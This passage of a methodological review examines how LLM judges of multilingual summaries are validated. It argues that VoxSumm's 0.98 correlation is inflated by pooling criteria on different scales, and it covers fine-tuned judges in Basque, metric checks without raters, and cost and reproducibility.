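VoxSumm reports the most impressive figure for an LLM judge on summaries that include a low-resource language, an overall Pearson correlation of 0.98 with human ratings. Three freelance raters per language scored 100 summaries by Gemini 3.1 Pro in French, Korean and Amharic. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the same summaries using G-Eval, which gives the LLM a written definition of each criterion. Jeon and colleagues call G-Eval a reliable stand-in for human judgement.

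They do not state which points went into the calculation, but these are very unlikely to have been single summaries rated on one criterion. By the square-root rule, a correlation of 0.98 requires the raters' average to have a reliability of at least 0.96. With three raters, any two would have to correlate at about 0.89, far above what trained raters usually reach on summaries.

The accompanying chart shows averages by language and criterion, which would give 12 points. Raters scored coherence, consistency and relevance from 1 to 5 but fluency from 1 to 3, so the fluency averages are bound to be much lower, for raters and judge alike. That difference alone produces a very high correlation. Suppose that the averages are as follows, with the raters' score before the slash and the judge's after it:

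| Language | Coherence, consistency and relevance (each) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| French | 4.8 / 4.4 | 2.9 / 2.7 |
| Korean | 4.6 / 4.6 | 2.8 / 2.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 4.8 | 2.7 / 2.9 |

This judge puts the three languages in exactly the wrong order on every criterion, yet Pearson's *r* over the 12 points is still 0.93. Pooling individual summaries across the four criteria would inflate the correlation in the same way. The 0.98 is therefore almost no evidence that the judge can tell a good Amharic summary from a bad one, especially as all the summaries came from one system that raters scored highly throughout. The study also reports correlations of 0.77 for BERTScore and 0.66 for XCOMET with human ratings of overall quality in ten languages. Those were measured on different summaries with a different rating scale, so comparing them with the 0.98 does not show that G-Eval is the better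 metric.

#### Training a judge

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested whether training improves open models as judges in English, Spanish and Basque. They machine-translated 100,000 English examples of scored answers to instructions and fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on them. On a Basque test set in the same format, the average correlation was 0.57 without training, 0.64 after training on English, 0.67 on Spanish, 0.72 on Basque and 0.77 on all three languages together. Training in another language thus improved judging in Basque, but training in Basque helped more. Leaving the scoring instructions in English worked better than translating them.

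These gains were measured on a test set in which GPT-4o wrote each answer to match a target score. The judge has to recover that target, so the correct scores are not human ratings. On a second test set with human ratings, fine-tuning made the larger models worse, and the small ones still trailed a large model that had not been fine-tuned. COMES also had trouble with summaries unlike those it was trained on. Nobody has yet run these trained judges on the BASSE summaries, which would be the natural test in Basque.

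#### Checking metrics without raters

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tried to evaluate metrics without human ratings. They had an LLM damage reference texts at six levels of severity, since a good metric should give lower scores as the damage grows. They then compared the resulting ranking of metrics with one based on human ratings. The two rankings agreed well for question answering in Czech and Slovak. For English summaries the agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which LLM did the damage, and for English-to-Hausa translation it never exceeded 0.54. The method depends on an LLM that writes the language well, so it is weakest in the languages with the fewest human ratings.

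### Accuracy, cost and repeatability

For the Indian summaries, two free metrics come close to a commercial judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. ROUGE-2 recall has a correlation of 0.262 with content ratings, against 0.261 for Gemini, and COMET has a correlation of 0.204 with coherence ratings, against 0.202. Both metrics run on an ordinary computer, though COMET runs best with a graphics card. The ROUGE variant was chosen using these same ratings, so it might not match Gemini in a new language. In Basque, GPT-4o's lead over the free metrics is larger on consistency than on fluency, where ROUGE-2 reaches 0.68 against GPT-4o's 0.76.

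LLM judges' scores are also harder to reproduce. Switching GPT-4.1's prompt from English to the language of the summary lowered its correlation on coherence from 0.240 to 0.168, and slightly raised its correlation on translations. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge's agreement with SummEval's raters depends on whether a five-point scale runs from 0 to 4, from 1 to 5 or from 3 to 7. Companies also withdraw old models, and their scores can then no longer be reproduced. DeepSeek-V3, the best judge in the Indian study, avoids that problem because it is an open model, but it has hundreds of billions of parameters and needs a server with several large graphics cards. Researchers who use a judge can at least record the exact model version and prompt, keep the scale fixed, and turn off random sampling, as Zubiaga and colleagues did.

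A small check against human ratings may cost less than many teams expect. Jeon and colleagues paid each rater $100 to score 100 summaries on four criteria, so three raters cost $300 per language. If a judge's true correlation with human ratings of single summaries is 0.6, a sample of 100 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.46 to 0.71, which is enough to tell a useful judge from one at 0.3. Showing that a judge beats COMET by the 0.02 to 0.04 found in the Indian languages would take several thousand summaries.
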